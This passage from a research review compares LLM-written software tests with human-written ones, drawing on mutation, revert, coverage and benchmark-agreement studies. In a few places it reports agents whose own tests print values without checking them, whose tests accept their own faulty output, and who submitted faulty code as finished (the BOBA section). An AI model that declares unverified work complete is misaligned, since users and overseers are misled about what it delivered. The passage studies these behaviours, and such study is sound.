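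Milanese and colleagues compared pull requests with agent involvement to those without, and their results were inconclusive. The pull requests with agent involvement added fewer test smells when they introduced new tests, but more when they changed old ones. Both differences were barely significant, and neither appeared in individual test methods. They also point out that a test with smells may still detect faults reliably.

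### Tests that agents write for themselves

Agents also write tests that nobody intends to keep. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied the test files that six models created while working on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had screened. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and wrote new test files in 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote them in 97.6%.

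In the files from the five models that wrote them regularly, the researchers found 44,196 statements that print a value from the running program and 8,796 assertions, a ratio of five to one. A statement such as `print(parse_date("1900-02-29"))` shows the agent what the function returns but doesn't check it, so a wrong result won't make it fail. Most of the assertions required an exact value (51.5% to 59.7%, depending on the model). Only 3.5% to 9.2% accepted a range or an approximate value, or expected a particular error.

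There was no human comparison group here either, and developers also print values when debugging. In the Java pull requests, by contrast, agents contributed tests for a project to keep, and those tests lacked a check less often than the human-written ones. The form of a generated test evidently depends on its purpose as well as its author, and a benchmark builder who collected agents' temporary files would get many that check very little.

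### Can anyone tell who wrote a test?

A classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, could combine all these small differences. If it could reliably separate generated tests from developer-written ones, that would prove that they differ, even if no single count showed it. No published study appears to have trained a classifier specifically for this purpose.

Research on code in general suggests that a classifier could often tell generated tests from developer-written ones. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) cites an earlier experiment that distinguished AI-written from human-written C code with 92% accuracy, and argues that individual models have recognisable styles. *CoDet-M4* (2025) reports that classifiers can identify which of five models, or a human, wrote a piece of code, though not perfectly. These results may not apply to tests, which are more formulaic than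 most code.

Yoshimoto and colleagues came closest to answering this directly for tests. They used CodeBERT, a model that turns code into a list of numbers, and plotted the results so that similar tests appeared near each other. In three projects, including the scheduling tool cal.com, the agents' tests were scattered among the human-written ones. In others, they overlapped with only some of the human-written tests, and in one, llmgateway, they were mostly separate. The plots reduce each list of hundreds of numbers to two, so tests that overlap in a plot might still be distinguishable.

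A classifier could accurately tell generated tests from human-written ones by relying on something trivial, such as whether a test has a docstring. In the figures from Vathana and colleagues, labeling tests with docstrings as generated and the rest as human-written would be correct for 19 of 29 generated tests and all 29 human-written ones, an accuracy of 83%. Prompting the model to leave out docstrings would reduce that accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing, without changing what the tests check.

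In *Improving the Readability of Automatically Generated Tests using Large Language Models* (2024), developers rated tests on a scale from very unreadable to very readable. Their ratings showed no significant difference between developer-written tests and generated tests that a language model had polished. However, the developers weren't asked to guess who wrote each test, and equally readable tests can still have obviously different styles.

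### When a difference in form matters

The form of tests matters a lot if they are used as training data. A model trained on 31-line tests full of docstrings will probably write more of them, and one trained on agents' temporary files may learn to print values instead of checking them. Form also matters if the tests are meant to represent what programmers do. Milanese and colleagues found that pull requests with agent involvement added new tests more often than other pull requests but were less likely to modify or delete old ones. Tests collected from agent-involved pull requests would therefore underrepresent the work of maintaining existing tests, even if each test looked natural.

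Many of these differences don't affect grading. The solver never sees the tests, and a docstring or a badly named variable can't turn a pass into a fail. Assertion roulette usually doesn't matter either. A developer needs to know which of five assertions failed, but if a benchmark requires all five to pass, the result is the same whether they are in one test or five.

Other features of a test's form can affect the verdict, such as incomplete mocks and assertions that require an exact error message. If generated tests contain more of either, they could reject more correct solutions. But a mock or an exact-message assertion doesn't show that a verdict is wrong, because the mock may be complete and the task description may specify the message. Someone has to compare what the test requires with what the task requires.

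## Do generated tests catch as many faults?

A test's length and style don't determine whether it detects a fault. To measure fault detection directly, researchers need programs with known faults. They insert faults, restore bugs that developers have fixed, or collect wrong solutions from people and models. Many studies instead report coverage, which is easier to measure because it doesn't require known faults, but a suite with high coverage can still miss most faults.

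### Running a line is not the same as checking it

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run when its tests run. Suppose `parse_date` relies on this function to recognise leap years:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Any call runs the function's only statement, so a single test reaches 100% line coverage even if it asserts nothing. A test that correctly asserts that 2024 is a leap year also reaches 100%, but it misses the fault, which is that the function has no rule for century years. Line coverage measures only how much of the existing code runs, so it can't show that a rule is missing.

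Mutation testing measures whether tests detect changes to a program. A tool makes many faulty copies of the program, called mutants, and runs the tests on each. The tests kill a mutant if at least one test gives a different result than on the original program, and the kill rate is the share of mutants killed. For `is_leap`, the tool might replace `==` with `!=`, or 4 with 2. An assertion that 2024 is a leap year kills the first mutant but not the second, because 2024 is also divisible by 2. Adding an assertion that 2022 is not a leap year kills the second mutant too.

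These two assertions still miss the century fault. A perfect kill rate would not reveal this, because mutation testing assumes the original program is correct. A correct assertion about 1900 would fail on the original program.

Historical-revert testing uses real bugs. A researcher takes a test that was added with a code change, confirms that it passes, then restores the old code and runs the test again. If the test now fails, it would have caught the bug. SWE-bench uses the same condition to classify a test as fail-to-pass. Historical-revert testing gives only one result per test, whereas mutation testing can give dozens.

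*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou et al., 2026) distinguishes triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program's output on the test's input differs from the correct program's output. It detects the fault if the faulty output also differs from the result the test expects. If a faulty program treats 1900 as a leap year, calling `is_leap(1900)` triggers the fault, but a test that expects `True` doesn't detect it.

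They measured both on faults made by five models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, in tasks from four benchmarks. They removed the 43,272 of 73,785 faulty programs (59%) that almost any test would reveal, and kept the most difficult remaining fault for each task, 6,066 in all. They assembled small suites of generated tests by adding random tests that raised coverage, until each suite covered as much as the whole pool. Suites built for line coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults, those built for branch coverage 38.9%, and those built to kill mutants 32.2%.

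The same suites detected only 1% to 2% of the faults. The models had written their assertions for faulty code, and many of those assertions accepted the code's output as correct. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) describes the same problem in workflows where one model writes both the program and its tests. When Hamidi and colleagues hid the code and had models derive the expected results from the task description, detection improved by only about 6.6% on average.

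Benchmark builders can avoid most of this second loss by taking the expected results from a correct reference solution, because a test then detects every fault its input triggers. The number of faults a suite catches then depends on its inputs, and high-coverage inputs exposed about a third of these difficult faults.

### Claude's tests compared with those of Django and pandas

*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (Leith, 2026) applied historical-revert and mutation testing to individual tests written by Claude and by people. Claude's tests came from Extractor, a tool that recovers data-format definitions from compiled Apple programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the whole tool and 1,423 tests over several weeks under Leith's direction. Only 22% of the episodes in which it wrote or edited tests followed a request for tests. This setting is closer to ordinary development than the comparison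 by Vathana and colleagues, where Gemini had seen the bug fixes.

Leith sampled the developer-written tests from pandas and from Django, a framework for building websites. Reverting the code change associated with each test caused failures in 288 of 298 Extractor tests, 342 of 350 Django tests and 334 of 350 pandas tests. Most of the tests that didn't fail ran the changed code but had an assertion that held for both the old and the new behaviour. For one such Extractor test, the commit had replaced a loose rule for recognising a data structure with a stricter one, but the test's only input satisfied both rules.

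Leith also ran two kinds of mutation test. One placed mutants in the lines that the test's commit changed. The other placed them anywhere in the code that the test ran, except shared setup code.

Finally, AI agents rated each test's design on seven points:

- whether the assertion checks what the test's name or description promises
- whether it is as precise as it can be without becoming fragile
- whether it checks behaviour or an incidental detail of the code
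- whether it contains a known bad pattern, such as an assertion that can't fail
- whether the setup creates the intended situation
- whether the purpose is stated
- whether the test checks one thing

An agent could rate a defect as critical only after demonstrating it by running the test, usually on code the agent had deliberately broken. Leith then checked every critical defect by hand.

| Measure | Extractor (Claude) | Django | pandas | Bound against Django | Bound against pandas |
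|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that fail when the change is reverted | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% | 3.3 points worse | 1.4 points worse |
| Mutants killed in the lines the commit changed | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% | 0.5 points worse | 2.4 points better |
| Mutants killed anywhere the test runs | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% | 5.9 points worse | 2.0 points worse |
| Tests with a critical design defect | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.3 points worse | 3.2 points worse |
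| Tests with a moderate design defect | 19.4% | 12.9% | 14.8% | Not given | Not given |

The last two columns are non-inferiority bounds, which show how much worse Extractor's tests could plausibly be. A bound of 3.3 points worse means that, at 95% confidence, Extractor's true rate is no more than 3.3 points below Django's. A bound of 2.4 points better means that, at the same confidence, Extractor's true rate is at least 2.4 points above Django's.

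The three projects had almost the same results on reverts. Extractor was ahead in one mutation test and slightly behind Django in the other. Leith also found that Extractor's whole test suite killed 58.8% of mutants, while the tests for a similarly sized part of Django killed 58.3%.

The design ratings are less favourable to Claude. The combined rate of moderate and critical defects is 21.5% for Extractor, 14.3% for Django and 15.1% for pandas, and chance alone would not usually produce differences this large. Leith's conclusion that Claude's tests are no weaker is based on the bounds for critical defects, which are rare in all three projects. That conclusion fits the fault-detection results better than it fits the ratings as a whole.

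One of Extractor's critical defects is in a test for a function that looks up a program image by name. The function first tries an exact match with the full path and later falls back on a partial match. The test was meant to check that the exact match takes priority, but its data contained only one image, so both methods found it. The test still passed when the exact match was deleted from the code. A Django test written by people has a similar flaw. It was meant to check for both an error and a deprecation warning, but the error always interrupts the check for the warning, so the test would still pass if a developer deleted the warning.

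### What the revert and mutation results leave out

The revert figures probably overstate how thorough all three sets of tests are. The raters judged seven Extractor tests to have weak assertions, and inspection confirmed a defect in each, yet five of the seven had passed the revert check. In three of those five cases, the commit had introduced the code under test. Reverting the commit left the test with nothing to call, so even a test with a useless assertion would have failed. If Claude's commits add new functions more often than Django's, this would raise Extractor's revert rate without its tests being any better. The check also raises false alarms, since 22 of the 38 tests it flagged across the three projects had no defect.

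Kill rates are also hard to interpret. One Extractor test killed 57% of the mutants in its commit, which is above average, but it never ran the function's branch for lowercase letters. Almost all the mutants were in the code around that branch and the one for uppercase letters. A low rate is still a useful warning. Five of the 42 Extractor tests with the lowest kill rates had a defect, compared with none of the 25 with the highest.

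The comparison also measures Claude's tests on faults in Extractor and Django's tests on faults in Django, and some code is easier to test than other code. Outside users had found and reported many of the Django and pandas bugs in the sample, and these may have been subtler than the ones Claude or Leith noticed during development. On the other hand, maintainers had reviewed the human-written tests, while nobody had reviewed Claude's.

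Leith looked for the same pattern in two projects with many Claude-written tests, the container registry Quay and the automation tool AWX. In these projects, the mutants could be anywhere in the code the tests ran. The tests killed 44.8% of them in Quay and 58.8% in AWX, in the same range as Django and pandas. The raters found critical defects in 8 of 214 Quay tests and 3 of 102 AWX tests. Including Extractor, they found 17 critical defects in 614 AI-written tests (2.8%), compared with 6 in 686 human-written ones (0.9%). The numbers are small, but critical defects seem somewhat more common in the AI-written tests.

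The model's version made a larger difference. Among Quay tests by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models, 24 of 233 (10.3%) had a critical defect. Leith left these tests out of the main comparison, so its results apply only to models released since February 2026. They also apply only to Python and Claude. According to Leith, other languages could give different results.

For benchmarks, the most important limitation is that these tests are meant to protect their own project, not to grade other solutions. Reverts and mutants show whether a test fails when the code gets worse, but not whether it would pass a correct program written another way. They also treat the current code as right, so they can't identify a test that requires a wrong result. Charoosaei and colleagues found many such tests when they gave Claude Haiku 4.5 faulty code.

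### Tests generated from a running program

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) generated tests specifically for grading in *ProgramBench*. In each of the benchmark's 200 tasks, a model receives a compiled program and its documentation, but no source code, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. The originals range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. In May 2026, none of nine models fully solved any task, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks.

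An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the tests in a loop:

1. The agent explores the program, its source code, its documentation and any existing tests.
2. It runs the program on various inputs and turns what it observes into assertions about printed output, exit codes or files. It also copies suitable tests from the project.
3. It measures line coverage and writes more tests for code that hasn't run.
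4. An automatic check flags weak assertions, and the agent revises them.
5. The pipeline discards tests that the original program doesn't pass every time, as well as tests that a dummy program passes.

For the compression tool zstd, for example, the agent wrote a test that compresses random data, changes one byte of the compressed file and checks that zstd reports the damage. The tests don't depend on how the source code is organised, so a model can use a different language or algorithm. The model can also run the original program to find the correct output for any input, which removes one common cause of false rejection.

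The loop produced far more tests than simpler methods. A single prompt asking for a comprehensive suite gave an average of 27.8 tests per task, and six specialised prompts gave 51.7. The final benchmark has 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task.

In a sample of 100 projects, the generated suites covered an average of 79.7% of the program's lines, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own suites. Much of this difference may reflect how much effort each project had put into testing. Yang and colleagues therefore also examined 12 projects with dedicated suites of behavioural tests, which run the whole program as a user would. On these projects, the generated suites averaged 62.2% and the developers' suites 66.1%. (Averaging the paper's figures for the individual projects gives 64.5% for the generated suites.) The generated suite had higher coverage in six of the 12 projects. It was more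 than 10 percentage points behind in four, including FFmpeg, where it covered 46.7% and the developers' suite 59.0%.

Both comparisons give the generated suites two advantages. The agent could see its coverage and had instructions to raise it, whereas developers may care more about whether the important features work. The generated suites also include developers' work, since the agent copied 20.5% of all the tests from the projects. The copied tests were especially useful for some large programs, such as PHP and the database SQLite.

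Tests with high coverage could still have very weak assertions. One early test requested a program's help text and asserted only that the program exited without an error. Another required the output to contain an asterisk. The automatic check looks for such patterns, including matches on fewer than 15 characters, assertions that accept either of two results, and code that suppresses failures.

To measure the effect of the check, Yang and colleagues ran the tests on a dummy program that did nothing useful. The dummy passed an average of 18.5% of a task's tests without the check and 3.7% with it. The pipeline then deleted the tests that the dummy still passed. The check also made the tests harder for real solutions. The share of tests that four leading models passed fell by 20 to 30 percentage points, but the models' ranking stayed the same.

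However, a dummy program is very easy to catch. A more realistic fault would be a rebuilt version of zstd that compresses files correctly but doesn't detect some kinds of damage, and the dummy results don't show how often the tests would reject it. Some of the remaining assertions are also loose. In a published example for the database DuckDB, a query should return only one name, but the test accepts any successful run whose output contains "Bob" and not "Alice". ProgramBench therefore shows that an agent can write tests that reach about as much code as developers' tests and require some real behaviour, but it doesn't directly compare how many realistic faults the two sets of tests catch.

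### Human errors and model errors

Contest sites offer a more direct measure because they hold thousands of real wrong solutions. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,840 problems from three such sites, with an average of 37 wrong human submissions per problem. They found that test suites built mainly from model-generated data missed human errors more often than model errors. When they plotted the errors with similar ones close together, the models' errors clustered tightly, while the human errors were widely scattered.

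They also examined LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems that uses a model to generate test inputs and a reference solution to supply the outputs. They took model-written solutions that had passed its tests and submitted them to LeetCode, which has its own private tests. LeetCode rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones, so generated tests miss faults in model-written code as well as human errors.

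Adding more tests of the same kind helps less and less, because the tests tend to miss the same faults. Ma and colleagues describe this with an approximate formula. Let p be the average chance that one test exposes a fault, and ρ the average correlation between tests, which is 0 if they succeed and fail independently and 1 if they always do so together. Then n tests are worth only about

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

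independent tests, and the chance of catching the fault is roughly 1 − (1 − p)^n_eff. Suppose p is 0.1 and ρ is 0.05. A hundred tests are then worth about 17 independent ones and catch 83% of faults. A thousand are worth just under 20 and catch 87%, and no number of tests would reach 88%. For `parse_date`, a generator that only produces dates between 2000 and 2050 will never expose the century fault, however many tests it makes.

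Their remedy, called SAGA, gives the model more information about how people solve each problem and where they go wrong. The model studies ten correct human solutions, as well as pairs consisting of a user's wrong submission and the same user's later correction. It then writes programs that generate difficult inputs, and a reference solution supplies the outputs. The team compared SAGA with other methods on 270 recent problems, using DeepSeek-V3 to write 50 tests per problem:

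| Method | Wrong submissions caught | Problems where the suite caught all of them |
|---|---|---|
| TestChain (a model writes complete tests) | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| EvalPlus (alters existing inputs) | 71.1% | 15.2% |
| Random inputs, as in LiveCodeBench | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| SAGA, correct human solutions only | 88.0% | 26.1% |
| SAGA, complete | 90.6% | 32.6% |

SAGA has an advantage here because it learns from wrong human submissions, and the score counts how many such submissions it catches. But the version that used only correct solutions also did better than the older methods. Even the complete version missed at least one wrong submission on two-thirds of the problems.

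In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) examined more closely why models' errors are alike. This was largely the same team, so the two studies aren't independent. They had four models (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and QwQ-32B) attempt 200 problems from the contest site AtCoder. They represented each wrong solution as a list with 1 for every official test it passed and −1 for every test it failed, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists. Most pairs of model solutions scored above 0.8, which means they had the same result on more than 90% of the tests. Pairs of human submissions scored lower.

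The models may still have made different mistakes. Two solutions that each fail a different one of 50 tests have the same result on the other 48, and so a similarity of 0.92. Nearly correct programs will therefore look alike whatever their faults. A second measure avoids this by counting the different patterns of passes and failures among the wrong solutions to each problem. Human submissions were more varied by this measure too.

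A model may overlook the same cases in its tests as in its programs. If it omits the century rule for leap years when writing `parse_date`, it may also fail to test the year 1900. Zhang and colleagues found that models' solutions passed their own tests more often than they passed the official tests. The difference was up to 5 percentage points when the model chose the inputs and the official solution supplied the expected outputs, and up to 40 points when the model wrote both. The larger figure suggests that the models often made the same mistake in the expected output as in the program. The models' tests still caught some of the models' own errors. They also exposed more kinds of human error than the official tests did on easy problems, but fewer on hard ones.

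Using several models reduces the overlap. In an experiment by Ma and colleagues using random tests for Codeforces problems, DeepSeek-V3's suites caught every wrong submission on an average of 20% of problems, Qwen2.5-72B's on 17%, and suites combining tests from both models on 26%. For harder problems, Zhang and colleagues got better tests by showing the model a correct human solution, but a written explanation of how to solve the problem made little difference.

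Neither study could have shown that generated suites catch more wrong solutions overall than the official tests. Both studies counted a submission as wrong only if the contest site had rejected it, so the official tests caught every wrong submission by definition. Neither study counted faults that a generated test exposed but the site had missed.

### Does the gap remain in newer work?

All the models in these two studies are now old, and later studies give only indirect evidence about whether current models' tests still miss human errors more often. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) suggests that ordinary collections of wrong solutions make test suites look better than they are, because many of the solutions fail in the same way. Its benchmark, TC-Bench, uses wrong contest submissions chosen to fail in ways as different as possible, and the best test-generation methods rejected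 only about 60% of them.

Zhou and colleagues report a much better result for AutoCode, whose tests accepted only 3.7% of wrong solutions. But one of their two benchmarks consists of model-written submissions, whose errors may be easier to catch, and neither benchmark was designed to make the errors as varied as possible. Hamidi and colleagues' results also suggest that many model errors are easy to catch, since 59% of the faulty programs they collected failed almost any test. They add that artificial mutants resemble models' faults less closely than human faults. A high kill rate may therefore be stronger evidence that a suite can catch faults in a project people maintain than that it can grade models.

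If a benchmark's test suite misses mainly mistakes that only people make, models' scores will still be accurate. The most important mistakes to catch are those that the model being tested shares with the model that wrote the tests. A suite can miss nearly all of these and still have a high average detection rate.

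## Do generated tests and human-written tests reach the same verdict?

A test suite that catches many faults can still be a poor grader, because it may also fail correct programs. To find out whether generated tests could replace human-written ones, researchers run both on the same solutions and compare the verdicts. In some studies the generated suites failed about half of the correct solutions, but in one they gave far fewer wrong verdicts than the developers' own tests.

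### Measuring agreement

The acceptance rate is the share of correct solutions that a suite passes, and the rejection rate is the share of wrong solutions that it fails. An ideal suite scores 100% on both. Papers on programming contests call these the true positive rate and the true negative rate. In security research, a "positive" is a detected vulnerability, so the rejection rate is called recall, and the false positive rate is the share of secure solutions that a suite wrongly rejects.

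To calculate either rate, someone has to know which solutions are correct. Cohen's kappa avoids this by comparing two suites only with each other. It corrects for chance, because two suites that fail nearly everything will often agree even if they check unrelated things. Suppose two suites grade 100 versions of `parse_date`:

| | Suite B passes | Suite B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Suite A passes** | 10 | 10 |
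| **Suite A fails** | 10 | 70 |

The suites agree on 80 versions. But each suite passes 20% and fails 80%, so two unrelated suites with the same pass rates would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of versions. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa doesn't show which suite is right when they disagree.

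### Tests written from an issue

Lu and colleagues used their benchmark SWEPatchTest to compare the verdicts of generated and official tests on real software projects. For 619 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE, they collected patches by 23 models and removed near-duplicates, which left 82,579 patches. Of these, 27,749 passed the official tests and 54,830 failed, and those verdicts served as the labels. Coding agents then wrote a test suite for each task from the issue and the unpatched code.

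Correct patches for the same task can look very different. In one task from the database Redis, the bug was that a script could pass a number in scientific notation to a command that accepts only plain integers. One correct patch changed the scripting code, and another changed a number-conversion library. Both would pass a test that runs a script and checks the stored value, but one of them could fail a test that looks for a call to a particular helper function.

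These are the results for six of the agents:

| Model | Fails the old code and passes the reference solution | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with no wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 80.24% | 40.64% | 5.98% |
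| Qwen3.8-max | 49.60% | 84.69% | 61.68% | 5.17% |
| GLM-5.3 | 38.77% | 85.36% | 53.55% | 3.72% |

The standard in the last column is strict because each task has 133 patches on average. A suite with a 99% chance of judging each patch correctly, independently of the others, would get all 133 right only 26% of the time. The acceptance rates are more worrying for a benchmark builder. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites accepted only half of the correct patches, so using them as graders would have roughly halved the score of a model that solved every task. Claude Opus 4.8's rates were more even, but its suites still misjudged about a quarter of each group, accepting 76.47% of correct patches and rejecting 74.12% of wrong ones.

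Two features of the study lower these rates. Lu and colleagues removed tasks whose bug a panel of test-writing models could consistently reproduce, so the remaining tasks are harder than usual. They also gave no credit in either direction when a run ended without a usable result.

Benchmark builders also have an advantage that these agents lacked, because they can discard any suite that the reference solution fails. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites gave the right result on both the old code and the reference solution in 59.29% of tasks. Even if all the correct patches they accepted belonged to those tasks, the average acceptance rate there could be at most 50.20 / 59.29, or about 85%. This filter would therefore remove many bad suites, but the surviving ones would still not accept at least 15% of correct patches on average. (For the other models in the table, the same calculation gives a limit of 95%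 or more, which says little.)

The results differed widely between benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites accepted 79.19% of correct patches on SWE-bench Multilingual but only 34.26% on DeepSWE, and they rejected 82.57% and 96.82% of incorrect patches, respectively. DeepSWE's tasks require larger pieces of work, so a test writer has more details to guess. But they also have fewer correct patches, and Lu and colleagues caution that the comparison can't isolate a cause.

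All these figures rest on the assumption that the official tests are correct. If an official test wrongly fails a working patch, a generated suite that rightly passes it loses credit. To reduce this problem, Lu and colleagues had a model score each task's official tests, dropped tasks whose tests scored below 80 out of 100, and reviewed the results by hand, though this can't have removed every error.

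In the Caddy task, only the official tests check the order of the addresses, and only the generated test requires an error for an empty setting. As a result, the generated test passed one patch that the official tests failed, and failed another that they passed. The issue doesn't specify either requirement, so someone who had read only the issue couldn't tell which suite was right about either patch. The calculation still counts both disagreements as mistakes by the generated suite.

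### Tests written from a fuller description

Generated suites also failed correct code when models worked from detailed specifications, so vague issues can't be the whole explanation. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) presented a benchmark in which coding agents carry out 20 consecutive requests on the same project. For each request, models used the developers' tests to write a specification, and were told to describe exactly the behaviour those tests check. Three other models then had to agree that the specification gave an engineer enough information to pass the tests.

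In a side experiment, four models wrote test suites from the specification alone, eight suites for one request in each project. Cuadron and Gupta ran these suites on the developers' own correct code and, where they had one, on a wrong implementation of the same request:

| | Claude Fable 5 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suites that pass the correct human code | 55.9% | 42.2% | 35.5% | 30.1% |
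| Suites that fail a wrong implementation | 13.0% | 83.5% | 68.5% | 50.8% |
| Projects with a wrong implementation to test | 7 | 20 | 8 | 10 |

The first row is solid evidence that suites like these would grade code unfairly. Some of the failures may come from broken test code, since 11% to 24% of the suites couldn't run. The second row is based on very few projects, so the true figure for Kimi K3, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 93%.

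A specification good enough for writing the program may not be good enough for testing it, because it covers only what the developers' tests check, and a new test can check any other behavior. In the earlier `parse_date` example, a programmer could satisfy the description whether or not the function accepted one-digit months, but a tester who included such a date had to guess the expected result.

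Reading the program before testing it didn't solve the problem. In a second experiment, Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review finished code and let them write and run tests. They paired each wrong implementation with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request, which gave 1,090 pairs. A reviewer's tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 1.8% to 12.8% of pairs, depending on the reviewer. The cases were difficult because the agents that wrote the faulty code had submitted it as finished, usually after running their own tests.

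*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone et al., 2025) compares generated tests with tests by programming experts on standalone problems. The tests are used to select model-written solutions that are good enough for training data. The sample contained 300 Python solutions, 200 that had passed the generated tests and 100 that had failed. Junior experts judged the generated tests and wrote additional ones, especially for edge cases and errors. Two senior experts then corrected and extended the juniors' tests.

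Kappa between the generated tests and the experts' tests was 0.07, compared with 0.77 between the junior and senior experts. Passing the generated tests therefore gave almost no indication of whether a solution would pass the experts' tests. Of the solutions that failed the generated tests, 49% passed the junior experts' tests.

The contrast between 0.07 and 0.77 is somewhat exaggerated. The senior experts started from the juniors' tests, so the two sets were bound to agree more than independent ones would. The generated tests were also weak by current standards, because an older model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote them from a simple prompt containing only the problem description, and nobody checked the expected results against a reference solution.

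Wrong expected results explain only part of the disagreement. Even among solutions whose generated tests the experts considered correct, kappa was only 0.09. The experts rated 53.6% of the generated tests as correct but incomplete and only 21% as correct and complete. Missing cases can explain why a solution passes the generated tests but fails the experts' tests. When a solution fails the generated tests but passes the experts' tests, either the experts' tests missed a fault or a generated test was wrong, because a correct test fails only wrong solutions.

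### Security tests that judged better than the developers' own

*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for security tests. The study took real vulnerabilities that developers had fixed, removed the affected feature from the code, and asked coding agents to write it again, sometimes without mentioning the security risk. The developers' security tests and a set of generated ones then graded the security of 2,450 solutions to 347 tasks, all of which had already passed the project's functional tests.

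| | Developer-written tests | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable solutions rejected | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Secure solutions wrongly rejected | 16.7% | 2.8% |
| – Python | 12.8% | 2.2% |
| – TypeScript | 21.1% | 3.7% |
| – JavaScript | 24.1% | 3.8% |
| Tasks where the suite rejected every secure solution | 33 of 183 | 4 of 183 |

Generated and developer-written tests were equally good at catching vulnerable code, but the developer-written tests wrongly rejected about six times as many secure solutions. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the false rejection rate is 12.0% to 22.0% for developer-written tests and 1.0% to 5.0% for generated tests.

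One task comes from Keras, a machine-learning library that can load models from files. A malicious file could run its own code while Keras loaded it, even in the library's safe mode. The developers fixed this by making Keras reject such files with an error containing the words "arbitrary code execution", and their test requires both the error and those words. One agent's solution rejected the file with a different message, and another loaded it in a restricted way that prevented the code from running. Both solutions were secure, but the developers' test failed them. The generated tests put harmless code in a file, tried to load it and checked whether the code had run, so both solutions passed.

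In another task, the program markdownify converts web pages to plain text and puts marks before each heading. It took the number of marks from the heading's tag, so a tiny page with a level-9999999 heading could make it produce millions of characters. The developers limited the level to six, and their test requires a level-10 heading to be converted like a level-6 one. Four agents' solutions failed the developers' test because they treated such headings as ordinary text, which is equally safe. The generated test instead checked that the output stayed under 1,000 characters.

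Wang and colleagues examined all 179 wrong verdicts. Tests that required a detail of the original fix caused 68 of the developer-written suites' 106 false rejections and 4 of the generated suites' 18. The developer-written suites also missed vulnerabilities in 30 cases, mostly because their tests tried only one input or one path through the code. Of the generated suites' 25 misses, 14 came from checks that couldn't observe the vulnerable behaviour, often because a mock object had replaced the relevant step. Nine of those 14 were in a single project that depends on outside services.

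The generated tests did better partly because of what they asserted. They checked that the attack had no effect in 87% of tasks, compared with 48% for the developers' suites. The other developers' suites mostly checked for the particular outcome that the fix produced. Even on the 82 tasks where both suites checked that the attack had no effect, the developers' tests rejected 12.7% of secure solutions and the generated tests rejected 3.1%. A test that makes this check can still fail a correct solution if it expects a single fixed value elsewhere.

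### How the labels affect the security result

For the 2,271 solutions on which the suites agreed, Wang and colleagues took the shared verdict as the truth. For the 179 on which they disagreed, a model attacked each solution to test whether it was secure, without being told which suite was which. The researchers checked 33 of the model's decisions by hand and overturned two.

This method can't detect an error common to both suites. If both accepted a vulnerable solution, it counts as secure. The rejection rates of about 98% therefore cover only the vulnerable solutions that at least one suite rejected, and the true rates are probably lower. This weakness affects both suites, so it doesn't explain why one made so many more false rejections.

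Kappa calculated from the published counts is about 0.80, far higher than the 0.07 that Gureja and colleagues found.

The scores also depend on the choice of labels. If Wang and colleagues had treated the developers' tests as correct, as Lu and colleagues did with the official tests, the generated suites would appear to accept 91% of secure solutions and reject 93% of vulnerable ones. With the labels they used, the figures are 97% and 99%. The difference comes from cases where the developers' tests were wrong but the disagreement would have been counted against the generated suites. A similar effect could have lowered the scores on SWEPatchTest, but an effect of this size wouldn't make a good suite appear to accept only half of the correct patches.

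This result covers only security tests, and the projects' own tests still decided whether each solution worked. The comparison also excluded tasks without a working test suite, including any the test-writing agent declined because it couldn't produce a reliable one.

### Accuracy on programming contests

Contest problems come closest to having one agreed answer. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured five test suites on 2,000 problems, using known verdicts on real submissions as labels. Half of the problems have a single correct output, while the rest allow several and need a checker program to judge the answer.

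| Suite | Correct accepted (one right output) | Wrong rejected (one right output) | Correct accepted (several right outputs) | Wrong rejected (several right outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 98.96% | 76.33% | 84.73% | 77.69% |
| HardTests | 98.33% | 79.25% | 86.56% | 75.37% |
| TACO | 96.46% | 83.70% | 82.67% | 85.48% |
| CodeContests+ | 96.02% | 85.72% | 96.62% | 84.04% |
| CodeContests++ | 95.86% | 96.31% | 96.38% | 96.05% |

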